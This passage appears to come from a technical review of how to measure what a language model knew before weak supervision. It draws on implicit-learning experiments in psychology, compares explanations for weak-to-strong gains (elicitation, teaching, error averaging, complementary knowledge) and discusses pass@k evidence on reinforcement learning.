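Untrained groups can also differ from chance for reasons unrelated to learning. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* (Reber and Perruchet, 2003) collected results from 16 untrained groups in grammar experiments, whose scores ranged from 45% to 60% and averaged 50.4%. If people had usually learned during the test, the average should have been clearly above 50%. The differences from chance more likely come from untrained people's preferences, for instance for simple or repetitive strings, which raise scores on some test materials and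 lower them on others.

This makes it risky to subtract the untrained group's score from the trained group's. If training replaces these preferences with knowledge of the grammar, both groups might score 60% for different reasons, and the subtraction would miss the learning. If the trained group scores 50% and the untrained group 40%, training may only have taught people to ignore misleading features.

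Dienes and Altmann reply in *Measuring learning using an untrained control group* that a difference between the groups still shows learning, whether or not the preferences stay the same. Perruchet and Reber reject this in *Why untrained control groups provide invalid baselines*. In the example of 50% against 40%, people learned something from training, but not necessarily any of the grammar. Reber and Perruchet found that control volunteers who had studied scrambled strings showed weaker preferences than those who had studied nothing, which makes the scrambled-string group a better comparison.

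### Double dissociations and state-trace plots

The example with the T and the Ls involved a single dissociation, in which something affects one measure and has no detectable effect on another. Many researchers trust a double dissociation more, in which one change affects only measure A and a different change affects only measure B. Unequal sensitivity seems unable to explain this pattern, since neither measure is consistently less sensitive.

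But Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argue in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can also produce double dissociations. Suppose knowledge is one quantity from 0 to 10. An easy test reaches its maximum score at 5, and a hard test detects only knowledge above 5. A lesson that takes someone from 2 to 5 improves only the easy score, while one that takes someone from 5 to 8 improves only the hard score.

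State-trace analysis can catch such cases. Researchers plot one measure against the other, with a point for each condition. If both measures depend on a single quantity, and neither score falls as that quantity grows, all the points must lie on one curve that never turns downward. The easy and hard tests pass this check, because their curve runs flat and then straight up. Suppose instead that people score 70% on the easy test and 55% on the hard one after one kind of training, and 60% and 65% after another. Unless the difference is due to measurement error, no single quantity can explain these scores, because each group did better than the other on one of the tests. According to *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, many dissociations in studies of reasoning and category learning disappear under this analysis.

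Research on implicit learning once seemed to offer a strong case of this kind. In 1988 Hayes and Broadbent had people try to make a simulated person on a computer act friendly. People could explain its behavior in the version where it reacted to their latest input, but not in the version where it reacted to the input before that. Changing the rule after people had learned the task hurt performance more in the version they couldn't explain. But when they also had to generate random letters or digits, the change hurt performance more in the version they could explain. Shanks and St. John thought this was a real problem for theories with one learning system. But when Green and Shanks repeated the experiments in 1993, the rule change hurt performance about equally in both versions.

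A sound state-trace result can show that more than one quantity changed, but not that a person or model contains separate systems. *State-Trace Analysis* (2015) reports simulations of a small artificial neural network in which changing the learning rate was enough to produce more than one curve. Chater, in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, raises a similar doubt about inferring separate systems from the effects of brain damage. If two tasks shared every step except the last, damage to either last step would impair one task and spare the other.

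The elicitation hypothesis predicts two quantities that can change separately, because weak training could change how readily a model uses its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. Two curves would fit that prediction, but they wouldn't identify the quantities.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of implicit learning accept some of these criticisms but think the critics use the wrong definition of unconscious knowledge. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, distinguish two thresholds. Knowledge is below the objective threshold if a person performs at chance when tested on it directly, and below the subjective threshold if the person does better than chance without knowing that they know anything. Dienes and Berry agree that direct tests bring out much of what people learn about artificial grammars, but they argue that the subjective threshold is closer to what people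 ordinarily mean by "unconscious".

In *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge*, Dienes describes two tests for unconscious knowledge that use confidence ratings. By the guessing criterion, people have unconscious knowledge if their answers are better than chance on the trials where they say they are guessing. By the zero-correlation criterion, they have it if they are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Experiments with artificial grammars have met both criteria, although the results usually also point to some conscious knowledge. Confidence ratings also help with the information criterion, because the experimenter doesn't have to know whether people relied on rules, letter pairs or remembered examples.

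People may differ in how sure they must be before they stop calling an answer a guess. This is also a concern in blindsight, where patients guess well but deny seeing anything.

Caution could produce such a gap. Suppose a faint light raises activity in a patient's visual system by an average of 1.2 standard deviations above its usual level. An experimenter first asks which of two moments contained the light. A patient who picks the moment with more activity will be right about 80% of the time. The experimenter then presents single moments and asks whether the patient saw anything. A patient who says yes only when activity is at least 2.5 standard deviations above its usual level will report about 10% of the lights, and will say yes on fewer than 1% of trials without a light. The patient seems quite capable on the first test and nearly blind on the second, even though their vision is the same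 in both.

Researchers can check for this by calculating d′, the measure of discrimination used for the mice, from each test. It separates discrimination from caution, and in this example it is 1.2 in both tests. When Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey made such a comparison with one blindsight patient in 1997, the patient still discriminated better when forced to choose, so caution alone couldn't explain that patient's blindsight.

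The defenders also have evidence that people learn more than letter pairs, or at least more than they can state. In one experiment described by Dienes and Berry, people wrote down the rules they had used to classify strings. Applying those rules classified 53% of the strings correctly, while the people themselves had scored 63%. This is weak evidence by the sensitivity criterion, because people leave things out of free descriptions.

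Experiments that moved the grammar to a new set of materials gave a stronger result. People who had studied whole strings could still apply what they had learned, but people who had studied only pairs could not. *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, Perruchet and Pacteau's reply to their critics, offers another explanation for success on such transfer tests, which is that people may do the abstracting deliberately during the test.

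*Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing* interprets its results as mainly implicit learning, partly because neither of its awareness measures reliably predicted how much people had learned. But Vadillo and colleagues warn against relying on the lack of a significant correlation. In one earlier study, a correlation of 0.42 was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with a true value from −0.14 to 0.77.

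### Using these designs on a model

Researchers who study weak supervision want to know what a model knew before weak training, and they don't have to settle what counts as unconscious. Most of the psychological designs have a counterpart that serves this purpose. Several of the counterparts below use a probe or a positive control. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activations. A positive control is a test case in which researchers know the hidden knowledge is present.

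| Design in psychology | Known error | Corresponding test on a model | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the incentive or cue | Caution or guessing changes the score | Try different prompts before any weak training | Separate discrimination from a general tendency to answer yes |
| Ask people for the rule they used | They used something simpler, such as letter pairs | Look for a concept inside a model that answers well | Include questions where the concept and simpler cues give different answers |
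| Find chance performance on one measure | The test is too small or too noisy | Prompt or probe the model and find nothing | Report the margin of error and run a positive control |
| Ask how confident people are | "Guess" may include faint confidence | Check accuracy where the model gives both answers nearly equal probability | Repeat with other wordings |
| Test people after a study phase | They learn from the test | Train a probe on the model's activations | Train the same probe on a network with no pretraining |
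| Measure relearning | Practice speeds up learning in general | Measure how many labels the model needs | Compare with an equally hard task that pretraining could not have covered |
| Look for a double dissociation | One kind of knowledge can produce it | Vary pretraining and weak labels separately | Plot two measures of knowledge against each other |

Small tests are as much of a problem here as in psychology. If a model's true accuracy on yes-or-no questions is 55%, a test with 100 questions has only about a 15% chance of detecting that the model is better than guessing. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 questions.

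Models are in some ways much easier to study than people. Researchers can save a model before weak training and run each test on a fresh copy, so that no test affects the next. They can also retrain the same starting model on correct, weak or scrambled labels. Palmeri and Flanery, by contrast, had to test different people, using a cover story, to find out how their volunteers would have done without the study phase. Repeated runs of one model can make the result for that model more precise, but a claim about models in general requires several models with separate pretraining.

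The analogy is weakest for fine-tuning. One meal could not teach Tolman's rats much about the maze, but fine-tuning often involves thousands of examples, so the model that passes the test is no longer the one whose knowledge was in question. Measurement can change people too. In one study that Shanks and St. John describe, people seemed aware of 18% of the relationships between stimuli when researchers asked only afterward, and 77% when they also asked during learning.

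Keeping an untouched copy of the model does not solve this problem, since the copy could fail the test with or without the knowledge.

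## Four explanations of a weak-to-strong gain

To find out where a weak-to-strong gain came from, researchers need observations on which the possible explanations differ. They can change the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes, for example, or use a student with no pretraining. There are four main explanations to compare:

- Elicitation: the labels got the student to use knowledge it already had.
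- Teaching: the student learned the rule for the task from the labels, and learned it better than the supervisor had.
- Error averaging: the supervisor's mistakes were irregular, so they largely canceled out when the student looked for a pattern in the labels.
- Complementary knowledge: the supervisor and the student each knew part of the task, and training combined the parts.

### Error averaging

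Error averaging assumes the least about the student. Suppose a task has 100 kinds of yes-or-no question, and all questions of one kind have the same right answer. The student can tell the kinds apart but has no information about the answers. The supervisor labels 25 questions of each kind, and each label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, so the supervisor's accuracy is 70%.

If the student can learn only one answer per kind, its best choice is the more common label. That choice is wrong only when at least 13 of the 25 labels are wrong, which happens 1.7% of the time. The student's accuracy depends on the number of labels as follows:

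| Labels per kind | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 70% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 70% | 92.2% |
| 25 | 70% | 98.3% |
| 51 | 70% | 99.9% |

With 25 labels per kind and a ceiling of 100%, PGR is 0.94, although the student had no latent knowledge of the answers.

Now suppose the supervisor is still 70% accurate, but its errors are systematic. It is always right on 70 kinds of question and always wrong on the other 30. All 25 labels for each kind agree, so the student learns the wrong answer for those 30 kinds and scores 70%. The gain is zero, and more labels would not help.

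Most real supervisors probably fall in between. A supervisor that always gets 20 kinds of question wrong and mislabels a random 12.5% of the other questions is also 70% accurate. Its student would correct the random errors, keep the systematic ones and score about 80%.

Averaging can also make a student worse than its supervisor. If the supervisor mislabels 60% of the questions of one kind, most of the 25 labels will usually be wrong, and the student has a 15% chance of learning the right answer, compared with the supervisor's 40% accuracy. Error averaging thus predicts that students do better than their supervisors on the kinds of questions the supervisors usually get right, and worse on the kinds they usually get wrong.

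Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied an extreme case in which the weak labels are barely better than random guesses. They proved that, depending on the conditions, the student either classifies almost perfectly or ends up guessing too. In the example with 100 kinds of question, a supervisor that is wrong 45% of the time could still produce a 98.3% accurate student, but the student would need about 440 labels per kind instead of 25.

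When the supervisor is a model, its errors aren't random in quite this sense. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that such a supervisor gets certain inputs wrong, with no separate source of noise corrupting its labels. Averaging can still work if those inputs are scattered among similar ones that the supervisor gets right, and if the student can't easily learn to tell the two apart.

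A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences will learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The post also argues that this must eventually stop working, because a capable enough student could learn the typos too. That would fit the chess results of Burns and colleagues, in which larger students recovered less of the gap for a given supervisor, though other explanations might also fit.

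### Gains without pretraining

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the setup in which Oliveira and Paquette's student beats its teacher without pretraining. Both models are two-layer networks with a random first layer, and training changes only the second layer. The student has many more neurons than the teacher, and its training stops early.

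Oliveira and Paquette give a formula that shows why stopping early helps. It treats the teacher's output as a sum of components, some varying smoothly with the input and others varying rapidly. An infinitely wide student that starts from zero copies each component at its own speed:

share copied after time t = 1 − e^(−speed × t)

The student copies smooth components quickly and rapidly varying ones slowly. In this model, the teacher's errors lie mostly in the rapidly varying components, near the limit of what its few neurons can represent.

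Suppose the correct function is a single fast component of size 1, with speed 1. The teacher captures 0.9 of it and adds a spurious slow component of size 0.3, with speed 0.01. The teacher's squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. By time 5, the student has copied 99.3% of the teacher's fast component but only 4.9% of the slow one, and its squared error is about 0.011. By time 500, it has copied nearly all of both, including the teacher's mistakes, and its squared error has risen to 0.099.

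Early stopping can't restore the missing tenth of the fast component, because the student can copy only what is in the teacher's output. As a result, whenever the correct function has a total squared size of 1, the student's squared error can't be much lower than the square of the teacher's squared error, which here is 0.10² = 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues proved such a limit for these networks. Oliveira and Paquette found that, for a target made of components of a single complexity, stopping at the right time brings the error within a constant factor of this limit. Their result depends on an approximation that they support with simulations but do not prove for these networks.

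If a component of the correct function is entirely absent from the teacher's output, the student doesn't learn it. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which the teacher's error is small overall but comes largely from a component too complex for the teacher's network. In this example, no choice of when to stop training the student improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor, however large the problem becomes.

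Regularizing the teacher well also limits the gain. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyzes ridge regression, which shrinks a model's weights toward zero to keep it from fitting noise. If the teacher's training shrank its weights by at least the best amount, a student trained by the same method can't beat it.

Medvedev and colleagues proved their limit for a student whose second layer starts at zero. Pretraining that layer can lift the limit.

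### Teaching

In the example with 100 kinds of question, the student learned every answer from the labels, so that was also teaching. But teaching can do things that averaging alone can't, such as letting a student answer questions on which its supervisor only guesses.

Suppose a supervisor judges film reviews only by their star ratings and guesses when there are none. If 60% of the reviews have stars and the ratings are always accurate, the supervisor gets those right plus half of the remaining 40%, for a score of 80%. The starred reviews also contain text, so a student that reads everything can learn from the supervisor's labels on them which phrases go with praise. If the student can then judge 90% of the reviews without stars correctly from their text, compared with the supervisor's 50%, and uses the stars for the rest, it will score 96% overall.

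*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes weak-to-strong gains to examples like the starred reviews, which contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The supervisor labels them correctly using the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from those labels.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a similar result for small convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. The supervisor is linear and can't learn the hard pattern, so it does no better than chance on examples that contain only that pattern. The student is nonlinear and learns the pattern without pretraining. So a student that answers questions its supervisor can't isn't necessarily drawing on latent knowledge.

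If teaching produced the gain, a student without pretraining should also achieve it, given enough labels and a suitable architecture. Removing the examples that contain both patterns should sharply reduce the gain, because the remaining labels would no longer connect the hard pattern to the right answers. A pretrained student that already understood review text would need far fewer of those examples.

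### Elicitation

If the student already has the relevant knowledge, the labels only have to indicate which part of it to use. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat the strong model as a mixture of latent concepts, such as different personas, and assume that the desired behavior is one of them.

In their example, the supervisor is Falcon-7B, a model told to answer questions like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in pirate slang that it was John Wayne. The correct answer is Paul Newman, so the label is factually wrong, but it is still excellent evidence of the intended persona.

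Suppose an answer in pirate slang is 100 times as likely from the pirate persona as from the model's usual one. Three such labels multiply the odds in favor of the pirate persona by a million. Both personas are about equally unlikely to name the wrong actor, so that mistake barely affects the odds. The elicitation explanation therefore predicts that a few labels can be enough, and that mistakes do little harm unless they point to the wrong concept.

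Ordinary fine-tuning may not work this way, because it trains the student to reproduce the labels' content as well as their style. In a simplified model with a biased supervisor, Somerstep and colleagues proved that the fine-tuned student keeps part of the supervisor's bias and part of its own. If training gives equal weight to the labels and the original student, at least a quarter of each squared bias remains, no matter how many labels there are.

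They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Falcon-7B's pirate answers and asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct". The fine-tuned model's reply offered help in pirate slang but contained no rhymes. The original GPT-3.5 had answered the same question easily.

In their alternative, called refinement, they put several of the weak labels in the strong model's prompt as examples, have it answer the training questions again, and fine-tune it on the new answers. With this method, GPT-3.5 named Paul Newman, still in pirate slang. Falcon-7B's label had named someone else, so the correct name very likely came from GPT-3.5's own knowledge.

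The mathematical case for refinement assumes that the strong model already has the right concept, and even then refinement may not be enough. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines existing methods in a similar framework and finds that none fully meets its criteria. It proposes another method with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical to implement.

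Unlike averaging, elicitation can produce a gain even when the supervisor's errors are systematic. Suppose the student already knows the answers to all 100 kinds of question, and the supervisor is always wrong on the same 30. The correct answers match 70% of the labels. If no other concept readily available to the student matches the labels better, training may lead it to answer correctly. But if the student also has an accurate idea of what a less capable model would say, that idea matches all the labels, and training will favor imitation. This is why Burns and colleagues worried that future models might be too good at imitating a human supervisor.

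The student's prior knowledge can also be incomplete. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) represent each input as a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with many dimensions. The correct score for a task depends only on how far the point lies along one direction in that space. From pretraining, the student knows a smaller subspace that contains this direction, but not the direction itself. The weak labels let the student find it.

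Awano and Suzuki proved that the number of training steps this takes depends on the size of the subspace, not of the whole space. In a simulation, the whole space had 1,024 dimensions and the subspace had 128. After 10,000 steps, neurons with a favorable starting point reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons that represented a different task stayed at about 1.0.

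Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse in the simulation. Even after 20 million steps, the neurons for the target task had not settled on the right direction, and many neurons for the other task had drifted toward that direction. This comparison is little evidence about the effect of weak labels themselves, because the training setups also differed. Fine-tuning used inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, while weak training drew them mostly from the 128 that mattered and transformed the supervisor's scores in a way that made the direction easier to find.

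The theory does not fully explain a weak-to-strong gain either. The supervisor's own error limits how precisely the student can find the direction. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its supervisor because it keeps its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialized supervisor never had. They show how weak labels can bring out partial knowledge efficiently, but not why the student would beat the supervisor on the task the supervisor was trained for. Finding the direction also involves some teaching, because the student didn't know it beforehand.

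### Complementary knowledge

A supervisor that is less capable overall may still know things the student does not. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes vocabulary and grammar, which are fairly easy to learn but specific to the language, and logical reasoning, which is harder to learn but useful in any language. A supervisor trained on the language might supply the vocabulary and grammar, while the student already has the reasoning from pretraining.

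The paper proves a version of this for small networks. After one step of training on the weak labels, the student has begun to learn the easy part of the task and still has the hard part from pretraining. Too much training on the same labels could make it forget the hard part, which the supervisor never learned.

The possible gain depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. Suppose the supervisor and the untrained student each answer 70% of questions correctly. If they are wrong on the same 30%, combining their answers can't help. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 9% of questions, so a student that always chose the correct answer when either model gave it would score 91%. A real student would score lower because it has no sure way to tell which answer is correct.

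If complementary knowledge contributes to the gain, replacing the supervisor with an equally accurate one that has different knowledge can therefore change the gain. Complementary knowledge could also let the student exceed the strong ceiling, because the supervisor may have knowledge that the strong model did not learn even from correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports evidence that both elicitation and complementary knowledge contribute to real gains.

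### General theorems about the gain

Some theorems that predict when a student will beat its supervisor don't assume any of the four explanations. Lang and colleagues prove results about label correction, in which the student gets right some of the examples its supervisor mislabeled, and coverage expansion, in which it does well on examples the supervisor left unlabeled.

They tested both on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. Some negative reviews contain "incredible", so some labels are wrong.

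The theorems rely on similarities between examples. Two reviews might count as neighbors if one is a paraphrase of the other. If a mislabeled review has many correctly labeled neighbors, a student that tends to give neighbors the same answer can't copy the mistake without also getting those neighbors wrong.

Lang and colleagues measure how well connected the mislabeled examples are with a number c. Take any sufficiently large group of correctly labeled examples that the student gets right. Its neighbors must make up a share of the mislabeled examples more than c times as large as the group's share of the correctly labeled ones. For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer, and under some further conditions, they show that

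student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + supervisor's error × (1 − 1.5c)

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of examples and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels. From those two numbers alone, the student's error could be as high as 40%. If c is 0.8, the bound is 20% + 20% × (1 − 1.2) = 16%, so the student must make fewer errors than its supervisor. Lang and colleagues extend their results to students that usually, but not always, treat neighbors alike.

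In the film review experiment, the student was a simple classifier that used the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The results, from the worst of five training runs, were mixed:

| Reviews | Supervisor's error where it gave a label | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error where there was no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

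The student corrected many of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. This fits the theory, whose error bound for positive reviews was 37%, higher than the supervisor's own error. The student also did much better than chance on unlabeled reviews of both kinds, which is evidence of coverage expansion.

A student that only counted words could have matched the supervisor's labels perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible", and it would then have gained nothing over the supervisor. The SentenceBERT student did better because its representation of the text made the supervisor's mistakes hard to copy. That representation came from pretraining, but the theorem would apply equally to one that came from the network's design.

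Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the gain to how much the student disagrees with its supervisor. Their main theorem covers models that predict a number. They call the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions the misfit, and prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point, and training moves the student to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. The inequality follows from a version of the Pythagorean theorem if the student can reach the correct predictions and every mixture of any two points it can reach. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund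 and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the loss commonly used to train language models.

The requirement that the student can represent the correct predictions is essential. A student that always answers yes may often disagree with its supervisor just because it is a bad student. If yes-or-no answers are scored as right or wrong, a student that disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of them could be anywhere from 20 points more accurate to 20 points less accurate, depending on which model is right when they disagree.

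Charikar and colleagues suggest in a footnote that supervisors with a large misfit are the best at eliciting what the student already knows. But their theorem requires only that the student can represent the correct answers after training, not that it had any information about them beforehand. They also say that a better representation may come from a more complex model or from more pretraining data. Confirming a theorem of this kind is therefore compatible with either elicitation or teaching.

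### Where the explanations differ

All four explanations can be true of the same training run, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. The table lists, for each explanation, the results we would expect if it alone accounted for the gain.

| Observation | Elicitation | Teaching | Error averaging | Complementary knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the right answers in the student before weak training | Present | Absent | Not needed | Present for part of the task |
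| Number of labels needed | Few, if they clearly identify the concept | Enough to learn the rule | Enough for random errors to cancel out | Enough to learn the supervisor's part |
| Student has no relevant pretraining | Gain disappears | Gain can remain, with enough labels | Gain can remain | Gain disappears |
| Supervisor's errors become systematic, with accuracy unchanged | Gain can remain, unless another concept fits the labels better | Student tends to learn the errors if it can represent them | Gain disappears | Gain can remain where the student's own knowledge is reliable |
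| An equally accurate supervisor with different knowledge replaces the first | Little change, if the labels indicate the same concept | Little change, if the labels still show the rule | Little change, if the errors are equally random | Gain changes |
| Questions the student gets right and the supervisor gets wrong | Ones the student already had the knowledge to answer | Ones covered by the learned rule | Ones similar to those the supervisor usually gets right | Ones that need the student's knowledge, alone or combined with the supervisor's |

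## Measuring what the student knows before weak training

If weak labels elicit knowledge, the student must have had that knowledge before it was trained on them. Researchers can look for it in a copy of the student saved before that training, first in its answers and then in its internal activations.

### Prompting

The simplest baseline is to prompt the model, either zero-shot, with only the question and perhaps some instructions, or few-shot, with a few solved examples added. Neither changes the model's weights. Few-shot prompts do supply some labels, but five yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 32 rules, so few-shot prompts are better at indicating a task the model already understands than at teaching a complicated one.

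Burns and colleagues compared both kinds of prompt with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks, using correct labels. Prompting worked poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply in the largest models, where prompts with five examples were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

Burns and colleagues then prompted the students with five weakly labeled examples. For the largest students, this matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better still. Five labels are too few to teach much or to average away errors, so the result is fairly good evidence that the largest students already knew how to do these tasks. This may not hold for tasks that people can't do. The researchers suspect that having seen versions of the tasks in pretraining helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

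A prompting baseline can also be too low for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as answer format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on math problems before and after brief reinforcement learning. When they counted only correct answers inside a particular wrapper, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% after training. But the model's use of the wrapper also rose, from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format, so the strict baseline would have understated the original model's ability.

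Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Suppose a model gives every true statement a 90% probability of being true and every false one 70%. If it answers "true" whenever the probability is above 50%, it calls everything true and scores 50% on a balanced test, even though its probabilities perfectly separate true statements from false ones.

A measure called AUROC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In this example it is 1.

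### Repeated sampling

A model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it occasionally. Language models choose their words partly at random, so researchers can ask the same question many times and check whether any answer is right. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

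A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100.

In practice researchers don't know p. They sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k answers would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three answers and 56 ways to choose three wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Researchers average this figure over all the problems in a test.

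Pass@k is useless for yes-or-no questions, because flipping a coin would give a pass@10 of 99.9%. Lucky guesses can also inflate it in mathematics, where graders usually check only the final answer. One proposed remedy, CoT-Pass@k, counts an answer only if another language model approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested it by inserting errors into solutions and found that the judging models did not reliably detect faulty steps.

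### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can reach?

The largest body of evidence from repeated sampling concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than weak supervision. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Much the same question applies to training on weak labels.

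Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from. For one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the results on 821 math problems kept out of training were:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
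| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts (pass@256). Both can happen if training makes the model more reliable on some problems and less reliable on others. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and training raises this to 80% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 56%, while pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 70%.

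Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in several model families and on coding and visual problems. On the 30 problems of a 2024 math competition, one base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 elementary problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the training did not produce new reasoning abilities. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, consistently raised pass@k well above the base model's.

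Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most such training stops too early and covers too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a more varied set of problems. They reported that it outperformed its base model across a wide range of k and solved some problems that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had.

Ordinary training has trouble producing such gains, because a problem the model never solves provides no successful attempt to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and defines success as solving previously unsolved problems with the same large number of attempts.

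Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, report that their model's average pass@256 fell during ordinary training. Some problems that the base model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. They attribute the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model succeeds on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training can't raise it but can make the model's attempts less varied.

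They therefore designed a method that concentrates training on problems the model has not yet solved in eight attempts. On the four tests, its pass@256 was 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 10 percentage points higher than the base model's. The 10-point gain represents three more problems solved in a 30-problem competition.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) found that much of the evidence on both sides is statistically fragile. Yang re-tested nine publicly available trained models under conditions like those in earlier work. Only one showed a statistically supported early lead over its base model followed by a loss to it, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

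The limit on answer length also affected the outcome. Base models tend to write longer answers, and answers cut off by the limit count as wrong. For one pair of models, Yang found no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), an apparent but unsupported one at 16,000, and a supported one at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's.

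On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, the ProRL model led its base model by 11.4 points with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128. Another model of the same size showed a similar crossover, but two models with 7 billion parameters did not. In other experiments, four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base model after about 200 attempts, while one trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead through 4,096. Weak-to-strong experiments usually use supervised fine-tuning, so the losses seen after reinforcement learning may not occur in them.

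Averages also hide large changes on individual problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Yang traced the losses at large k to 2% or 3% of the problems, on which the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. The trained models had improved on most other problems of similar difficulty.

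Du and colleagues took 29 problems that another small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. They sampled the version from before reinforcement learning 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. In a separate experiment with much longer training, accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they interpret as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

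So far, reinforcement learning appears mostly to make solutions the base model can already produce more likely, though there is some evidence that it also produces new ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that new behavior is most likely to appear on problems near the edge of what the base model can do.

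### Where to draw the boundary

This dispute is partly about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. Li and Liu count a behavior as elicited if it was already in the model's accessible support, the set of behaviors the model can practically produce, and as created otherwise.

They explain why elicitation can look like creation with a formula for a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, then for each possible answer

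new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu call this a free-energy view, because physicists use the same mathematics to describe how a system balances low energy against disorder.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000:

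| Chance of a correct answer before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% |

Training can therefore turn a success that almost nobody would have noticed beforehand into the normal result without teaching the model anything new. The formula also overestimates success in the rarer cases, because real training can reinforce a correct answer only if the model happens to produce one.

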